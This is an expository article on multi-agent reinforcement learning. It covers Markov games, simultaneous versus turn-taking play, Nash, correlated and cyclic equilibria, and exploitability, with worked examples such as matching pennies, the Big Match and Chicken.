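# Equilibrium and coordination in multi-agent reinforcement learning when agents act simultaneously

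## The basic model of several learners acting at once

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. An agent is any program that observes the environment and picks actions. At each step all the agents act, the environment changes in response to their combined actions, and each agent receives a numerical reward, which it tries to accumulate over time. Typical settings are teams of warehouse robots, cars at a junction, trading programs in a market and opponents in a video game. The field takes its learning methods from single-agent reinforcement learning and its notions of a good outcome from game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide.

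### Learning with one agent

The usual model of a single learner is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition kernel P(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a reward r(s, a, s′) for each transition. "Markov" means that, given the current state and action, earlier events don't affect what happens next.

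A policy is a rule giving the probability π(a | s) of each action in each state. We compare policies by adding up the rewards they bring, with later rewards scaled down by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. This sum, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, is the return. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35 per cent as much as an immediate one. The textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) gives an equivalent interpretation in which 1 − γ is the probability that the process stops after any given step.

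The value V(s) is the expected return from state s under the best policy. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a first and following the best policy afterwards. They satisfy the Bellman equation:

V(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a), where Q(s, a) = Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) [ r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) ].

To evaluate some other policy, one replaces the maximum with an average weighted by π(a | s).

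Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, gives the example of a corridor with three cells, left, middle and right. A step succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the agent where it is. Entering the right-hand cell gives a reward of 1 and ends the task, and γ = 0.9. The value of the middle cell satisfies V(M) = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.9 × V(M), so V(M) = 0.8/0.82 ≈ 0.976. The value of the left-hand cell satisfies V(L) = 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.976 + 0.18 × V(L), so V(L) ≈ 0.857. The best action in each cell depends only on the values of the cells it can lead to. Randomising brings no benefit, because every finite MDP has an optimal policy that assigns one action to each state. Garrido-Merchán traces nearly all the difficulties of the multi-agent case to the loss of one or the other of these properties.

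### The Markov game

A Markov game extends the MDP to n agents. It consists of:

- a finite set S of states, with a probability distribution over starting states;
- for each agent i, a finite set Aᵢ of actions;
- a transition kernel P(s′ | s, a), where a = (a₁, …, aₙ) is the joint action, the list of actions the agents choose in the same step;
- for each agent i, a reward function rᵢ(s, a, s′);
- a discount factor γ.

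All agents see the current state, and each chooses an action from its own set. Their choices together form the joint action. The environment then draws the next state and gives each agent its own reward. The agents see the new state and the joint action, and the cycle repeats. Each agent chooses only its own action, but its reward and the next state depend on the whole joint action.

A Markov game reduces to an MDP when there is only one agent, and to a normal-form game, a table with one entry per joint action, when there is only one state and one step. In a general Markov game, if we know the value each agent expects from later states, we can build a similar table at every state, called the stage game. Each entry gives each agent's immediate reward plus its discounted future value. For example, if a joint action gives an agent a reward of 2 and leads for certain to a state worth 10 to that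 agent, its entry at γ = 0.9 is 2 + 0.9 × 10 = 11. The entries change whenever the agents' later behaviour changes.

Shapley introduced the model in *Stochastic Games* (1953) for two players with opposed interests, and many authors still call it a stochastic game. Solan and Vieille, in *Stochastic games* (2015), describe it as the first general dynamic model of a game. Littman brought it to reinforcement learning in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* (1994), objecting that an MDP can represent other agents only as fixed parts of the environment. In *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"* (2019), Littman observed that MDPs, although a special case of the model, came later, since Shapley's convergence result dates from 1953 and MDPs from 1957.

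### What "simultaneously" means

Agents act simultaneously when none of them observes the others' current actions before choosing its own, even if they choose at different times. Suppose one bidder seals an offer in an envelope on Monday and a rival writes another on Tuesday without opening the first. The rival has the same information it would have had if both had written at the same moment, so the two bids are treated as simultaneous.

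If one bidder sees its rival's bid before choosing its own, the game changes, because its bid can depend on the rival's. With two possible bids each, the second bidder then has four deterministic rules available instead of two, since it can make either bid in response to each one it might see.

The agents' choices are still simultaneous if the environment carries out their actions one after another, as long as all the agents commit to their actions first. In the grid version of soccer that Littman used for experiments, both players select a move and the program then executes the two moves in random order. The order can decide who ends up with the ball, but both players have already chosen their moves by then. Turn-taking games such as chess also fit the model, because in each state one agent has a real choice and the other has a single dummy action.

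In a Markov game, agents can see the state, and only the others' current actions are hidden. If agents also cannot see the full state, as in card games, the model becomes a partially observable stochastic game. Hidden states cause separate problems, which also occur in turn-taking games.

### Kinds of policy

The most general policies are history-dependent, meaning their action probabilities can depend on all the states and joint actions so far. One example is tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move in a repeated game. A Markov policy depends only on the current state and the time step, while a stationary policy depends only on the current state. The time step matters when play has a fixed end. A football team one goal down will take risks in the 89th minute that it would avoid in the 10th, even with the players standing in the same places. Adding the time step to the state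 turns a Markov policy into a stationary one.

In a one-step game, a policy is a probability distribution over actions, which game theorists call a mixed strategy. A joint policy specifies the behaviour of all agents. It is a product policy if the agents randomise independently given the state, so that the probability of a joint action is π₁(a₁ | s) × … × πₙ(aₙ | s). Garrido-Merchán describes this in programming terms as the agents making n calls to a random number generator. If they share a single call instead, their actions can depend on one another. Correlated equilibria, covered in later sections, rely on this possibility.

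### Best response, Nash equilibrium and exploitability

Uᵢ(π) is agent i's expected return from the start of the game under joint policy π, and π₋ᵢ is the policies of all the other agents. A best response to π₋ᵢ is a policy that maximizes agent i's expected return while π₋ᵢ stays fixed.

Finding one is a single-agent problem. If the others follow stationary policies, their random choices are, for agent i, simply more randomness in the environment. Averaging over their actions gives a kernel that involves only agent i's own action:

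Pᵢ(s′ | s, aᵢ) = Σ π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) P(s′ | s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ), summed over the others' actions a₋ᵢ.

The same averaging applies to the rewards. The agent's problem is then equivalent to an MDP, as Neyman notes in *From Markov Chains to Stochastic Games*. The agent therefore has a best response that is stationary and deterministic, even when the other agents' policies are random.

A Nash equilibrium is a product policy π in which every agent plays a best response to the others, so Uᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) ≤ Uᵢ(π) for every agent i and every alternative policy πᵢ′. This condition only covers one agent deviating alone, so two agents might both gain by changing together. John Nash proved in 1950 that every finite normal-form game has such an equilibrium. For Markov games, *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games* credits Shapley with proving that a stationary equilibrium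 exists when two players have opposed rewards, and Fink with extending the result to any number of players and any rewards.

Learning algorithms seldom land exactly on an equilibrium, so one needs a measure of the distance still to go. Exploitability is the total amount the agents could gain if each switched, alone, to a best response:

exploitability(π) = Σᵢ [ max Uᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) − Uᵢ(π) ], with the maximum over all policies πᵢ′.

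No term is negative, because an agent can always keep its current policy. The sum is therefore zero exactly when the policies form a Nash equilibrium. Some authors divide it by the number of agents.

Matching pennies shows the calculation. Two agents each choose heads or tails. Agent 1 wins if the choices match and agent 2 wins if they differ. Each entry gives agent 1's payoff, then agent 2's.

| | Agent 2: heads | Agent 2: tails |
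|---|---|---|
| Agent 1: heads | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Agent 1: tails | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

Suppose agent 1 plays heads with probability 0.7 and agent 2 plays heads with probability 0.4. Their choices match with probability 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.46, so agent 1's expected payoff is 0.46 − 0.54 = −0.08 and agent 2's is 0.08.

Agent 1's best response is always tails. Agent 2 plays tails 60 per cent of the time, so always playing tails would earn agent 1 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, a gain of 0.28. Agent 2's best response is also always tails. Agent 1 plays heads 70 per cent of the time, so the two choices would differ that often and agent 2 would earn 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, a gain of 0.32. The exploitability of the pair is 0.28 + 0.32 = 0.60.

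More generally, if the agents play heads with probabilities p and q, the exploitability is |2p − 1| + |2q − 1|. It is zero only at p = q = ½, the game's unique Nash equilibrium.

In larger games, one can estimate a policy's exploitability by training an opponent against it. Littman did this with learned soccer policies, freezing each one and training a challenger to beat it. A policy trained by ordinary single-agent methods against a random player won 99.4 per cent of its games against random players but none against its challenger. Because a trained challenger may fall short of a true best response, the real exploitability may be higher than the measured one.

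Low exploitability does not guarantee payoffs close to those of an equilibrium. In an example from Albrecht and colleagues, agent 1 chooses A or B and agent 2 chooses C or D. The payoffs to agents 1 and 2, in that order, are 100, 100 at (A, C); 0, 0 at (A, D); 1, 2 at (B, C); and 1, 1 at (B, D). At (B, D), agent 1 would lose by switching and agent 2 would gain 1, so the exploitability is 1. Yet the only Nash equilibrium is (A, C). Raising both payoffs at (A, C) to a million would leave the exploitability of (B, D) unchanged.

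### Opponents, partners and mixtures

The problems that can arise in a Markov game depend heavily on how the agents' rewards are related. In a zero-sum game the rewards always add up to zero, so with two agents one's gain is the other's loss, as when a kicker and a goalkeeper each pick a side in a penalty kick. In a team game all agents receive the same reward, as when two people carry a sofa through a doorway and either both succeed or both fail. General-sum games place no restriction on the rewards. For example, two drivers approaching a narrow bridge from opposite ends both want to avoid a collision, but each would rather go first.

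Two environments with the same states, actions and transitions can be different types of game if their rewards differ. In level-based foraging, a test problem that Albrecht and colleagues use throughout their book, robots on a grid collect items, some of which need several robots at once. If every robot earns a point whenever any robot collects an item, it is a team game. If only the robots that took part earn the point, the robots have reason to compete for items that one can collect alone and to cooperate on the rest.

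The theory is most complete for two-player zero-sum games, the only case Littman's 1994 paper addressed. In 2019, Littman still thought it unclear whether general-sum games have a meaningful solution. Some general-sum games are more tractable, including potential games, in which a single function reflects every agent's incentive to deviate.

### Computing an equilibrium and learning one

In planning, an algorithm knows the transition kernel and every reward function, so it can search for an equilibrium without anyone playing the game. In learning, the agents start without that knowledge and have only samples, each consisting of a state, the actions they took or saw, their own reward and the next state. Albrecht and colleagues note that game theory usually assumes full knowledge of the game, whereas multi-agent reinforcement learning usually assumes that an agent does not even know its own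 reward function in advance. Much practical work falls in between, using a simulator that produces samples on demand but no explicit table of probabilities. Planning methods do not always work for learning, and Garrido-Merchán considers this the most common source of confusion in the area.

Q-learning is the standard example of learning from samples with one agent. After each step it moves its estimate part of the way towards what it has just observed:

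Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ],

where α is the size of the adjustment. In a finite MDP the estimates converge to the true values if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and α shrinks slowly enough.

Central learning is one of two simple ways to apply a single-agent method to several agents. It treats the whole group as one agent whose actions are the joint actions. With three foraging robots that have six actions each, the learner chooses among 6³ = 216 joint actions, and every extra robot multiplies that number by six. The central learner also needs a single reward to maximise. In a team game, it can use the reward that all the agents share. In a zero-sum game, the agents' rewards always sum to zero, so every policy looks equally good if the learner maximises the sum. In other general-sum games, maximising the sum may produce a joint policy from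 which some agent would gain by deviating.

In independent learning, each agent runs its own copy of the algorithm with its own actions and reward, and treats the other agents as part of the environment. Each foraging robot again has only six actions to consider. But the agent's problem is a true MDP only while the others' policies stay fixed. In matching pennies, when agent 2 plays heads with probability 0.4, heads is worth −0.2 to agent 1. If learning raises agent 2's probability to 0.6, heads becomes worth +0.2, and agent 1's earlier experience now favors the wrong action, although the rules have not changed. Researchers call this non-stationarity. Independent learners who take turns at chess face it too, so it does not come from simultaneous choice.

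## What changes when no agent sees the others' move

To isolate the effect of simultaneous choice, one can take a single game and change only what each player sees before acting.

### One game under three rules

Two players each choose action 1 or action 2. The row player receives 1 if the choices match and 0 if they differ, and the column player loses that amount, so the game is zero-sum. If both choose action 1, they play again; otherwise the game ends. The discount factor is 1/2.

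Let v be what the game is worth to the row player when both play as well as possible. The stage game, in payoffs to the row player, is:

| | Column: 1 | Column: 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row: 1 | 1 + v/2 | 0 |
| Row: 2 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose first that the players choose simultaneously. The row player wants a probability p of action 1 that leaves the column player nothing to exploit. It expects p(1 + v/2) if the column player chooses 1, and 1 − p if the column player chooses 2. These are equal when p = 1/(2 + v/2), and the row player then expects 1 − p whatever the column player does. Since this is also the value of the game,

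v = (1 + v/2) / (2 + v/2), which rearranges to v² + 3v − 2 = 0.

The positive solution is v = (√17 − 3)/2 ≈ 0.562, with p ≈ 0.438. The table is symmetric, so the column player also chooses action 1 with probability 0.438. The row player uses action 1 less than half the time even though matching on action 1 pays more. If the row player chose both actions equally often, the column player would always choose action 2 and hold the row player to 0.5.

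If the row player moves first and the column player sees the move, the column player picks the other action, the game ends, and v = 0. If the column player moves first and the row player sees the move, the row player always matches it. The column player then does best to choose action 2, which loses it 1 and ends the game, because action 1 would lose it 1 + v/2. So v = 1. Both moves still happen within one step, so the discounting is the same in all three versions. The row player therefore gains 0.562 from hiding its own move and a further 0.438 from seeing the column player's move.

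Only the chosen action has to stay hidden. The row player could announce that it plays action 1 with probability 0.438 and lose nothing, as long as the column player doesn't see which action is drawn. This follows from the minimax theorem, which von Neumann proved in 1928: in a finite zero-sum game, it makes no difference which player fixes its probabilities first.

### Random policies and a different Bellman equation

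In an MDP, an agent that knows the action values can take the highest-valued action in each state. In the matching game, any deterministic stationary policy guarantees the row player only 0, because an opponent who knows the policy can always mismatch. The row player also can't work out how to mix its actions from the equilibrium action values alone. Against a column player who chooses action 1 with probability 0.438, both of the row player's actions are worth 0.562. The row player should choose action 1 with probability 0.438 and action 2 with probability 0.562, but the column player's incentives determine those probabilities, and they can't be recovered from two equal values.

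The Bellman equation changes accordingly. For two players with opposed rewards, where a and b are their actions and r is the first player's reward, it becomes

v(s) = val [ r(s, a, b) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a, b) v(s′) ].

Here val is the value of the zero-sum game whose table has one entry for each pair (a, b). Renault (2019) points out in *A tutorial on Zero-sum Stochastic Games* that with one player the table has a single column, so its value is the largest entry and a deterministic choice attains it. In a turn-taking game, every state's table has a single row or a single column, so val is a minimum or a maximum. Only states where both players have more than one action require solving a game. Shapley's value iteration, covered in a later section, solves one such game per state in every round.

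Simultaneous moves can also make a game's value irrational. Every reward and probability in the matching game is a whole number and the discount factor is 1/2, yet the value contains √17. The value of a two-by-two game with random optimal play is a fraction whose numerator and denominator both depend on the entries, so when the entries themselves contain v, the result is a quadratic equation. In a turn-taking zero-sum game, once both players fix deterministic policies, the values solve a system of linear equations, so rational data give rational values. Avrachenkov, Ejov and colleagues (2017), in *Ordered field property for zero-sum stochastic games*, credit Shapley with observing that simultaneous games can have irrational values. They proved that the values are always algebraic, meaning roots of polynomials with integer coefficients, if the data are.

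Even games with one live state can have any real algebraic number as their undiscounted value. In these games, called absorbing games, the state never changes again once play leaves the live state. The undiscounted value is the limit of the discounted values, with rewards multiplied by 1 − γ, as γ approaches 1. Oliu-Barton and Vigeral (2023), in *Absorbing games with irrational values*, constructed the first absorbing games with rational payoffs and transition probabilities but irrational undiscounted values. They conjectured that m actions per player are enough to produce any real root of an irreducible polynomial of degree m with rational coefficients. Asadi and Chatterjee (2026), in *Values of Absorbing Recursive Games Express All Real Algebraic Numbers*, proved the conjecture. For example, a game with three actions per player can have a value of exactly the cube root of 3. An algorithm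 therefore cannot in general write the value of a simultaneous game as a fraction, and has to approximate it or describe it as the root of an equation.

### Turn-taking games between two opponents

Turn-taking zero-sum games keep the convenient properties of MDPs. Both players have optimal policies that are stationary and deterministic, so a search only has to consider a finite number of candidates. Strategy iteration is one way to search:

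1. Start with any deterministic policy for player 1.
2. Compute player 2's best response, which is an MDP problem, and the resulting value of every state.
3. In each state that player 1 controls, switch to a better action if these values reveal one.
4. Repeat until no switch helps.

Hansen, Miltersen and Zwick (2010), in *Strategy iteration is strongly polynomial for 2-player turn-based stochastic games*, proved that strategy iteration takes at most on the order of (m/(1 − γ)) log(n/(1 − γ)) rounds, where n is the number of states, m the total number of actions and γ the discount factor. "Strongly polynomial" means that, for a fixed γ, the number of arithmetic operations depends only on the numbers of states and actions, however many digits the rewards and probabilities have. The discount factor must be fixed because the number of rounds can grow exponentially if γ may be arbitrarily close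 to 1.

No comparable result exists for exact solutions of simultaneous zero-sum games. Their optimal policies can mix actions with any probabilities, so an algorithm cannot find one by improving step by step through a finite list of candidates. *On the Complexity of Stationary Nash Equilibria* (Hansen and Nie, 2025) describes the exact complexity of finding optimal stationary policies as open. It cites a proof that the task is at least as hard as deciding whether a sum of square roots exceeds a given integer, a problem with no known polynomial-time algorithm.

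Simultaneous and turn-taking games differ less when an approximate answer is enough. *Monotone Contractions* (2024) treats approximating a simultaneous game's value and solving simple stochastic games, a standard class of turn-taking games, as instances of one problem. Both require finding the fixed point of a function that preserves the order of value estimates and brings any two of them closer together.

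### The Big Match

With discounting, both players in a simultaneous zero-sum game still have optimal stationary policies, although these may be random. Without discounting, even that can fail. The standard example is the Big Match, which Gillette introduced in 1957. In each round the column player chooses left or right while the row player chooses to stop or wait:

| | Column: left | Column: right |
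|---|---|---|
| Row: stop | 1 for ever | 0 for ever |
| Row: wait | 0, play on | 1, play on |

The row player wants a high long-run average payoff. It benefits from waiting when the column player chooses right, but it also wants to stop in a round when the column player chooses left.

If the row player could see the column player's choice, it would stop on left and wait on right, and get 1 in every round. If the column player could see the row player's choice, it would answer stop with right and wait with left, leaving the row player with 0. When the players move simultaneously and rewards are discounted and again multiplied by 1 − γ, the value is 1/2 at every discount factor. The column player achieves this by choosing left and right with equal probability. The row player's optimal policy is to stop with probability (1 − γ)/(2 − γ) in each round, which is about 0.091 at γ = 0.9 and 0.0099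 at γ = 0.99.

As γ approaches 1, this stopping probability shrinks to zero. In the limit the policy never stops, so it earns nothing against a column player who always chooses left. A fixed positive stopping probability is no better, because the row player will eventually stop on 0 if the column player always chooses right. Letting the probability vary with the round number doesn't help. If the row player is certain to stop eventually, the column player always chooses right. Otherwise, the column player chooses right until the remaining chance of a stop is negligible, and left from then on. In both cases, the row player's guaranteed average is zero.

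Blackwell and Ferguson showed in 1968 that the row player can get arbitrarily close to 1/2 by using the history of play. In Renault's account of the proof, the row player picks a whole number M and tracks d, the number of times the column player has chosen right minus the number of times it has chosen left. Each round, the row player stops with probability 1/(d + M + 1)². With M = 9, this probability is 0.01 in the first round, 0.04 when left leads by five, and 0.0025 when right leads by ten. Choosing left often keeps the row player's current payoffs low, but increases the risk that the row player will stop on left and collect 1 for ever.

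The squares make the column player's two choices equally good. If a game still in progress counts as 1/2, the policy with parameter M guarantees an expected worth of at least M/(2(M + 1)) after any number of rounds, which is 0.45 for M = 9. If the column player starts with left, the row player stops with probability 0.01 and gets 1. Otherwise, the row player continues as if M were 8, with a guarantee of 4/9, so the expected worth is at least 0.01 + 0.99 × 4/9 = 0.45. If the column player starts with right, stopping yields 0. Otherwise, the row player continues as if M were 10, with a guarantee of 5/11, so the expected worth is again at least 0.99 × 5/11 = 0.45.

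Over the first T rounds, the row player's average payoff is at least M/(2(M + 1)) − M/(2T). A larger M raises the long-run guarantee but takes more rounds to approach it. At 1,000 rounds, M = 9 and M = 99 both guarantee 0.4455, and after that M = 99 guarantees more, with a limit of 0.495. These guarantees are for averages taken from the first round. *General limit value in zero-sum stochastic games* (2014) shows that no policy can keep the row player's average payoff close to 1/2 over every sufficiently long stretch of rounds, however late the stretch begins.

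No policy guarantees the row player exactly 1/2. In the first round where a policy would stop with positive probability p, the column player can choose right and then randomise equally for the rest of the game, which leaves the row player with (1 − p)/2. To guarantee 1/2, the row player would have to keep p at zero after every history, and so would never stop.

Mertens and Neyman (1982), in *Stochastic games have a value*, extended the positive result to every undiscounted zero-sum game with finitely many states and actions. In their construction, a player always follows an optimal policy for some discounted version of the game, but changes the discount factor during play. The player becomes more patient after high recent payoffs and gives more weight to immediate reward after low ones. This construction is unnecessary in turn-taking games. According to *Thresholds for sensitive optimality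 and Blackwell optimality in stochastic games* (2025), both players in those games have deterministic stationary policies that are optimal at every discount factor above some threshold.

### Why an independent learner's values go out of date

So far, both players have known the game. If each player instead learns the game with its own copy of Q-learning, it faces a true MDP only while the other's policy stays fixed.

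Suppose the row player learns the matching game from above while the column player chooses action 1 with a fixed probability of 0.7. Action 2 has a value of 0.3. Action 1 gives a reward of 1 and leads to another game 70 per cent of the time, so Q(1) = 0.7 × (1 + Q(1)/2), which gives Q(1) ≈ 1.077. Q-learning converges to these values, and the greedy policy is always to choose action 1.

Now the column player also starts learning and finds that it loses nothing by always choosing action 2. The row player's true values are now 0 for action 1 and 1 for action 2, but its table still contains 1.077 and 0.3. With a step size of 0.1, each loss multiplies Q(1) by 0.9, so a greedy row player loses 13 games in a row before Q(1) drops below 0.3. It then switches to action 2 and wins every game until the column player, whose own table is now out of date, changes its behaviour. The convergence theorem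 for Q-learning covers only the first phase, because it assumes the probabilities generating the samples stay the same.

Slower learning doesn't remove the problem, because near equilibrium very small changes in one player's behaviour reverse the other's best response. If the column player chooses action 1 with probability 0.45, the row player should always choose action 1, which is worth 0.581, compared with 0.55 for action 2. If that probability drops to 0.43, the row player should always choose action 2, which is worth 0.57, compared with 0.553 for action 1.

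If the row player sees the column player's choice first, its values still change as the column player learns, because the value of another game depends on how the column player will behave in it. But matching is always the best reply, so a row player that has learned to match never has to unlearn it. In longer turn-taking games such as chess, an agent may have to unlearn a move, since one that was good against a weak opponent may be bad against a stronger one. When agents move simultaneously, non-stationarity can change which action is best even if the consequences are immediate.

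When agents in a team game choose simultaneously and several joint actions are equally good, each agent may aim for a different one, even though they have no reason to outwit each other.

### Difficulties that turn-taking games share

Once the players' interests are neither identical nor opposed, some of these problems appear without any hidden moves. Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman, in *Cyclic Equilibria in Markov Games*, gave a turn-taking example in 2005. It has two states, and player 1 acts in state 1 and player 2 in state 2. The acting player can keep the game in its own state or send it to the other. The discount factor is 3/4, and the rewards are:

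| Move | Player 1's reward | Player 2's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 keeps | 1 | 0 |
| Player 1 sends | 0 | 3 |
| Player 2 keeps | 3 | 1 |
| Player 2 sends | 0 | 0 |

A player that always keeps earns 1 per step in its own state, which is worth 1/(1 − 3/4) = 4. If player 2 keeps, player 1 prefers to send, because it collects 3 per step from the next step on, which is worth 9. If player 1 sends, player 2 prefers to send the game back and collect 3 each time player 1 sends again, which is worth about 5.14. If player 2 sends, player 1 gets nothing by sending and prefers to keep. If player 1 keeps, player 2 also prefers to keep, which leads back to the first case. So no pair of deterministic stationary policies is an equilibrium, even though each player sees everything before it moves. In the only stationary equilibrium, player 1 sends with probability 2/3 and player 2 sends with probability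 5/12.

Two actions can be worth the same to one player but different amounts to the other. At the equilibrium, keeping and sending in state 1 are both worth 4 to player 1, but they are worth 4 and 6, respectively, to player 2. Player 1's choice between them therefore affects how valuable state 1 is to player 2, and so whether player 2 wants to send. This cannot happen in a zero-sum game, because two actions that are worth the same to one player are also worth the same to its opponent.

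Value iteration cannot resolve such ties. It starts from guessed state values, computes the value of each action, lets each player choose, and uses the choices to update the state values. The first five rounds, with state values starting at zero, are below. Each pair gives the acting player's values for keeping and sending, in that order.

| Round | Player 1: keep, send | Player 2: keep, send | Choices |
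|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | both keep |
| 2 | 1.75, 2.25 | 1.75, 0 | 1 sends, 2 keeps |
| 3 | 2.69, 3.94 | 2.31, 2.81 | both send |
| 4 | 3.95, 1.27 | 3.11, 3.23 | 1 keeps, 2 sends |
| 5 | 3.96, 2.21 | 3.43, 2.43 | both keep |

The choices are back where they began, and Zinkevich and colleagues proved that the state values never converge to those of the stationary equilibrium. They also showed that for every game of this type, there is another with different rewards and a different equilibrium policy but exactly the same equilibrium action values. An algorithm that computes only action values cannot distinguish the two games, so better estimates of those values would not be enough to find the equilibrium policy.

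They proposed accepting the cycle as the answer. In a cyclic equilibrium, the players repeat a fixed sequence of stationary policies, following a shared clock, and no player can gain by deviating at any point in the sequence. They proved that value iteration finds such a cycle in two-state games like this one. The players have to use the policies in the reverse of the order in which value iteration produces them, because it works backwards from the end of play.

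Hansen and Nie's results confirm that finding a stationary equilibrium in a general-sum game is PPAD-hard even when there are only two players and they take turns. If the numbers defining a two-player turn-taking game are rational, the game always has a rational stationary equilibrium, but with three players every stationary equilibrium may be irrational. So irrational solutions are a sign of simultaneous choice in zero-sum games, but not in general-sum games.

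Zinkevich and colleagues also tested how often value iteration fails, using randomly generated games with a discount factor of 0.75. In turn-taking games with two to five states, nearly half of the failures occurred in games that had no deterministic stationary equilibrium; in the rest, one existed but value iteration did not find it. In 26 per cent of simultaneous games with ten states and three actions per player, none of the variants they tried reached a stationary equilibrium. Cycles were far easier to find. Value iteration settled into a cycle of at most 100 policies in 99.99 per cent of the turn-taking games, and one variant reached a cyclic equilibrium in about 99 per cent of the simultaneous games.

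## Kinds of equilibrium and how hard they are to compute

A cyclic equilibrium drops the requirement that policies be stationary, meaning that they stay the same over time. Another way to relax Nash equilibrium is to let the agents' random choices depend on one another. This makes an equilibrium easy to compute in a one-step game, but it may not help in a general-sum Markov game if the policies also have to be stationary.

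### Correlated and coarse correlated equilibrium

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each either swerves or dares the other to swerve. Each entry gives driver 1's payoff, then driver 2's.

| | Driver 2: swerve | Driver 2: dare |
|---|---|---|
| Driver 1: swerve | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| Driver 1: dare | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

The game has three Nash equilibria. In two of them, one driver dares and the other swerves. In the third, each driver swerves with probability 2/3, so they crash with probability 1/9. Swerving then has an expected payoff of 6 × 2/3 + 2 × 1/3 = 14/3, and daring has an expected payoff of 7 × 2/3 = 14/3, so neither driver can gain by switching.

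Now suppose a mediator picks one of the three outcomes without a crash, each with probability 1/3, and privately tells each driver its own part. A driver who hears "dare" knows the other will swerve, so obeying yields 7 and disobeying yields 6. A driver who hears "swerve" knows the other is equally likely to swerve or dare, so obeying yields (6 + 2)/2 = 4 on average and disobeying yields 7/2 = 3.5. Both drivers therefore obey, and each expects (6 + 2 + 7)/3 = 5, more than 14/3.

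The mediator's distribution is a correlated equilibrium (CE), a notion that Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. Let μ(a) be the probability of joint action a, and uᵢ(a) agent i's payoff from it. Then μ is a CE if, for every agent i, every recommended action aᵢ and every alternative aᵢ′,

Σ μ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) [ uᵢ(aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) ] ≤ 0, summed over the others' actions a₋ᵢ.

In a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE), an agent has to decide whether to follow the mediator before it hears its recommendation. There is one inequality for each agent and each alternative aᵢ′:

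Σ μ(a) [ uᵢ(aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(a) ] ≤ 0, summed over all joint actions a.

A driver who ignores the mediator in Chicken faces an opponent who swerves with probability 2/3. Either action then gives an expected payoff of 14/3, which is less than the 5 the driver can expect from taking part.

Every CE is a CCE, because adding up the CE inequalities for one alternative action over all recommendations gives the CCE inequality for that action. With two actions per agent the converse also holds, since always swerving differs from obeying only when the recommendation is to dare. With three actions, a CCE may not be a CE. Suppose the drivers can also stall. If both stall, each gets 1. If only one stalls, that driver gets 0 and the other gets 3. The mediator now gives each of the three earlier outcomes probability 0.3 and has both drivers stall with probability 0.1. Following the mediator has an expected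 payoff of 0.3 × 15 + 0.1 × 1 = 4.6, while committing in advance to swerving or to daring gives 4.5, and committing to stalling gives 0.1. No commitment does better than following the mediator, so this is a CCE. It is not a CE, because a driver told to stall knows the other will stall too, and could get 3 instead of 1 by disobeying.

A Nash equilibrium is a CE in which the agents' actions are independent. That independence makes it hard to compute. The CE and CCE inequalities are linear in the probabilities μ(a), so a linear program can find a solution, including the one with the highest total payoff, in time polynomial in the size of the payoff table. In Chicken, this gives probability 1/2 to both drivers swerving and 1/4 to each outcome where only one dares, for an expected payoff of 5.25 each. In a Nash equilibrium, μ(a) has to be a product of the agents' separate probabilities, so the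 constraints are no longer linear. An average of two Nash equilibria is always a CE, but usually not a Nash equilibrium. For example, tossing a coin to decide which driver dares averages two Nash equilibria, but it makes the drivers' actions depend on each other.

### Where the correlation comes from

Agents that act separately need some way to coordinate their random choices. A mediator can do this by sending each agent a private recommendation, as a traffic controller sends each vehicle its own instructions. Agents can also agree on a random seed before they separate, but a shared seed can achieve less than private recommendations. Once everyone has seen the same signal, the agents choose independently, so their strategies must form a Nash equilibrium if no agent is to gain by deviating. In Chicken, a public coin toss to decide who dares gives each driver an average payoff of 4.5, and no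 public signal can guarantee both drivers an expected payoff above 14/3. The payoff of 5 requires that a driver told to swerve doesn't know whether the other will swerve too.

Agents' actions can also become correlated through past play, without a mediator. If the agents learn from experience in suitable ways, the frequencies of their joint actions approach a CE or CCE, as a later section explains.

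### Equilibria of Markov games

In a Markov game, a joint policy π can assign a distribution over joint actions to each state. Every time play reaches a state, a mediator or shared random device draws a new joint action from that state's distribution. If agent i deviates to its own policy πᵢ′, the others keep acting as π prescribes, but agent i's actions no longer depend on theirs. Write πᵢ′ × π₋ᵢ for the resulting joint policy and Vᵢ(s; π) for agent i's expected return from state s. Then π is an approximate Markov CCE with accuracy ε if no agent can gain more than ε:

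Vᵢ(s; πᵢ′ × π₋ᵢ) − Vᵢ(s; π) ≤ ε.

The theorems below scale rewards so that returns lie in a fixed range, such as 0 to 1, which makes values of ε comparable between games.

Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang (2022), in *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games*, distinguish two versions of this condition. It must hold from every state in a perfect equilibrium, but only on average over the distribution of starting states in a non-perfect one. A perfect equilibrium in which the agents randomise independently is called a perfect Nash equilibrium or Markov perfect equilibrium.

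Perfect and non-perfect Nash equilibria differ in states that play never reaches. Suppose agent 1 can stop, which gives a reward of 1 to agent 1 and 3 to agent 2, or continue to a second state, where agent 2 can share, for 2 each, or punish, for 0 each. If play always starts in the first state, a policy of stopping for agent 1 and punishing for agent 2 is a non-perfect Nash equilibrium, because agent 1 would get 0 by continuing and agent 2 never has to act. It is not perfect, because agent 2 would gain 2 by sharing if play started in the second state. Agents that learn from experience cannot find out what to do in states they never reach, so learning algorithms can in general guarantee only the non-perfect version.

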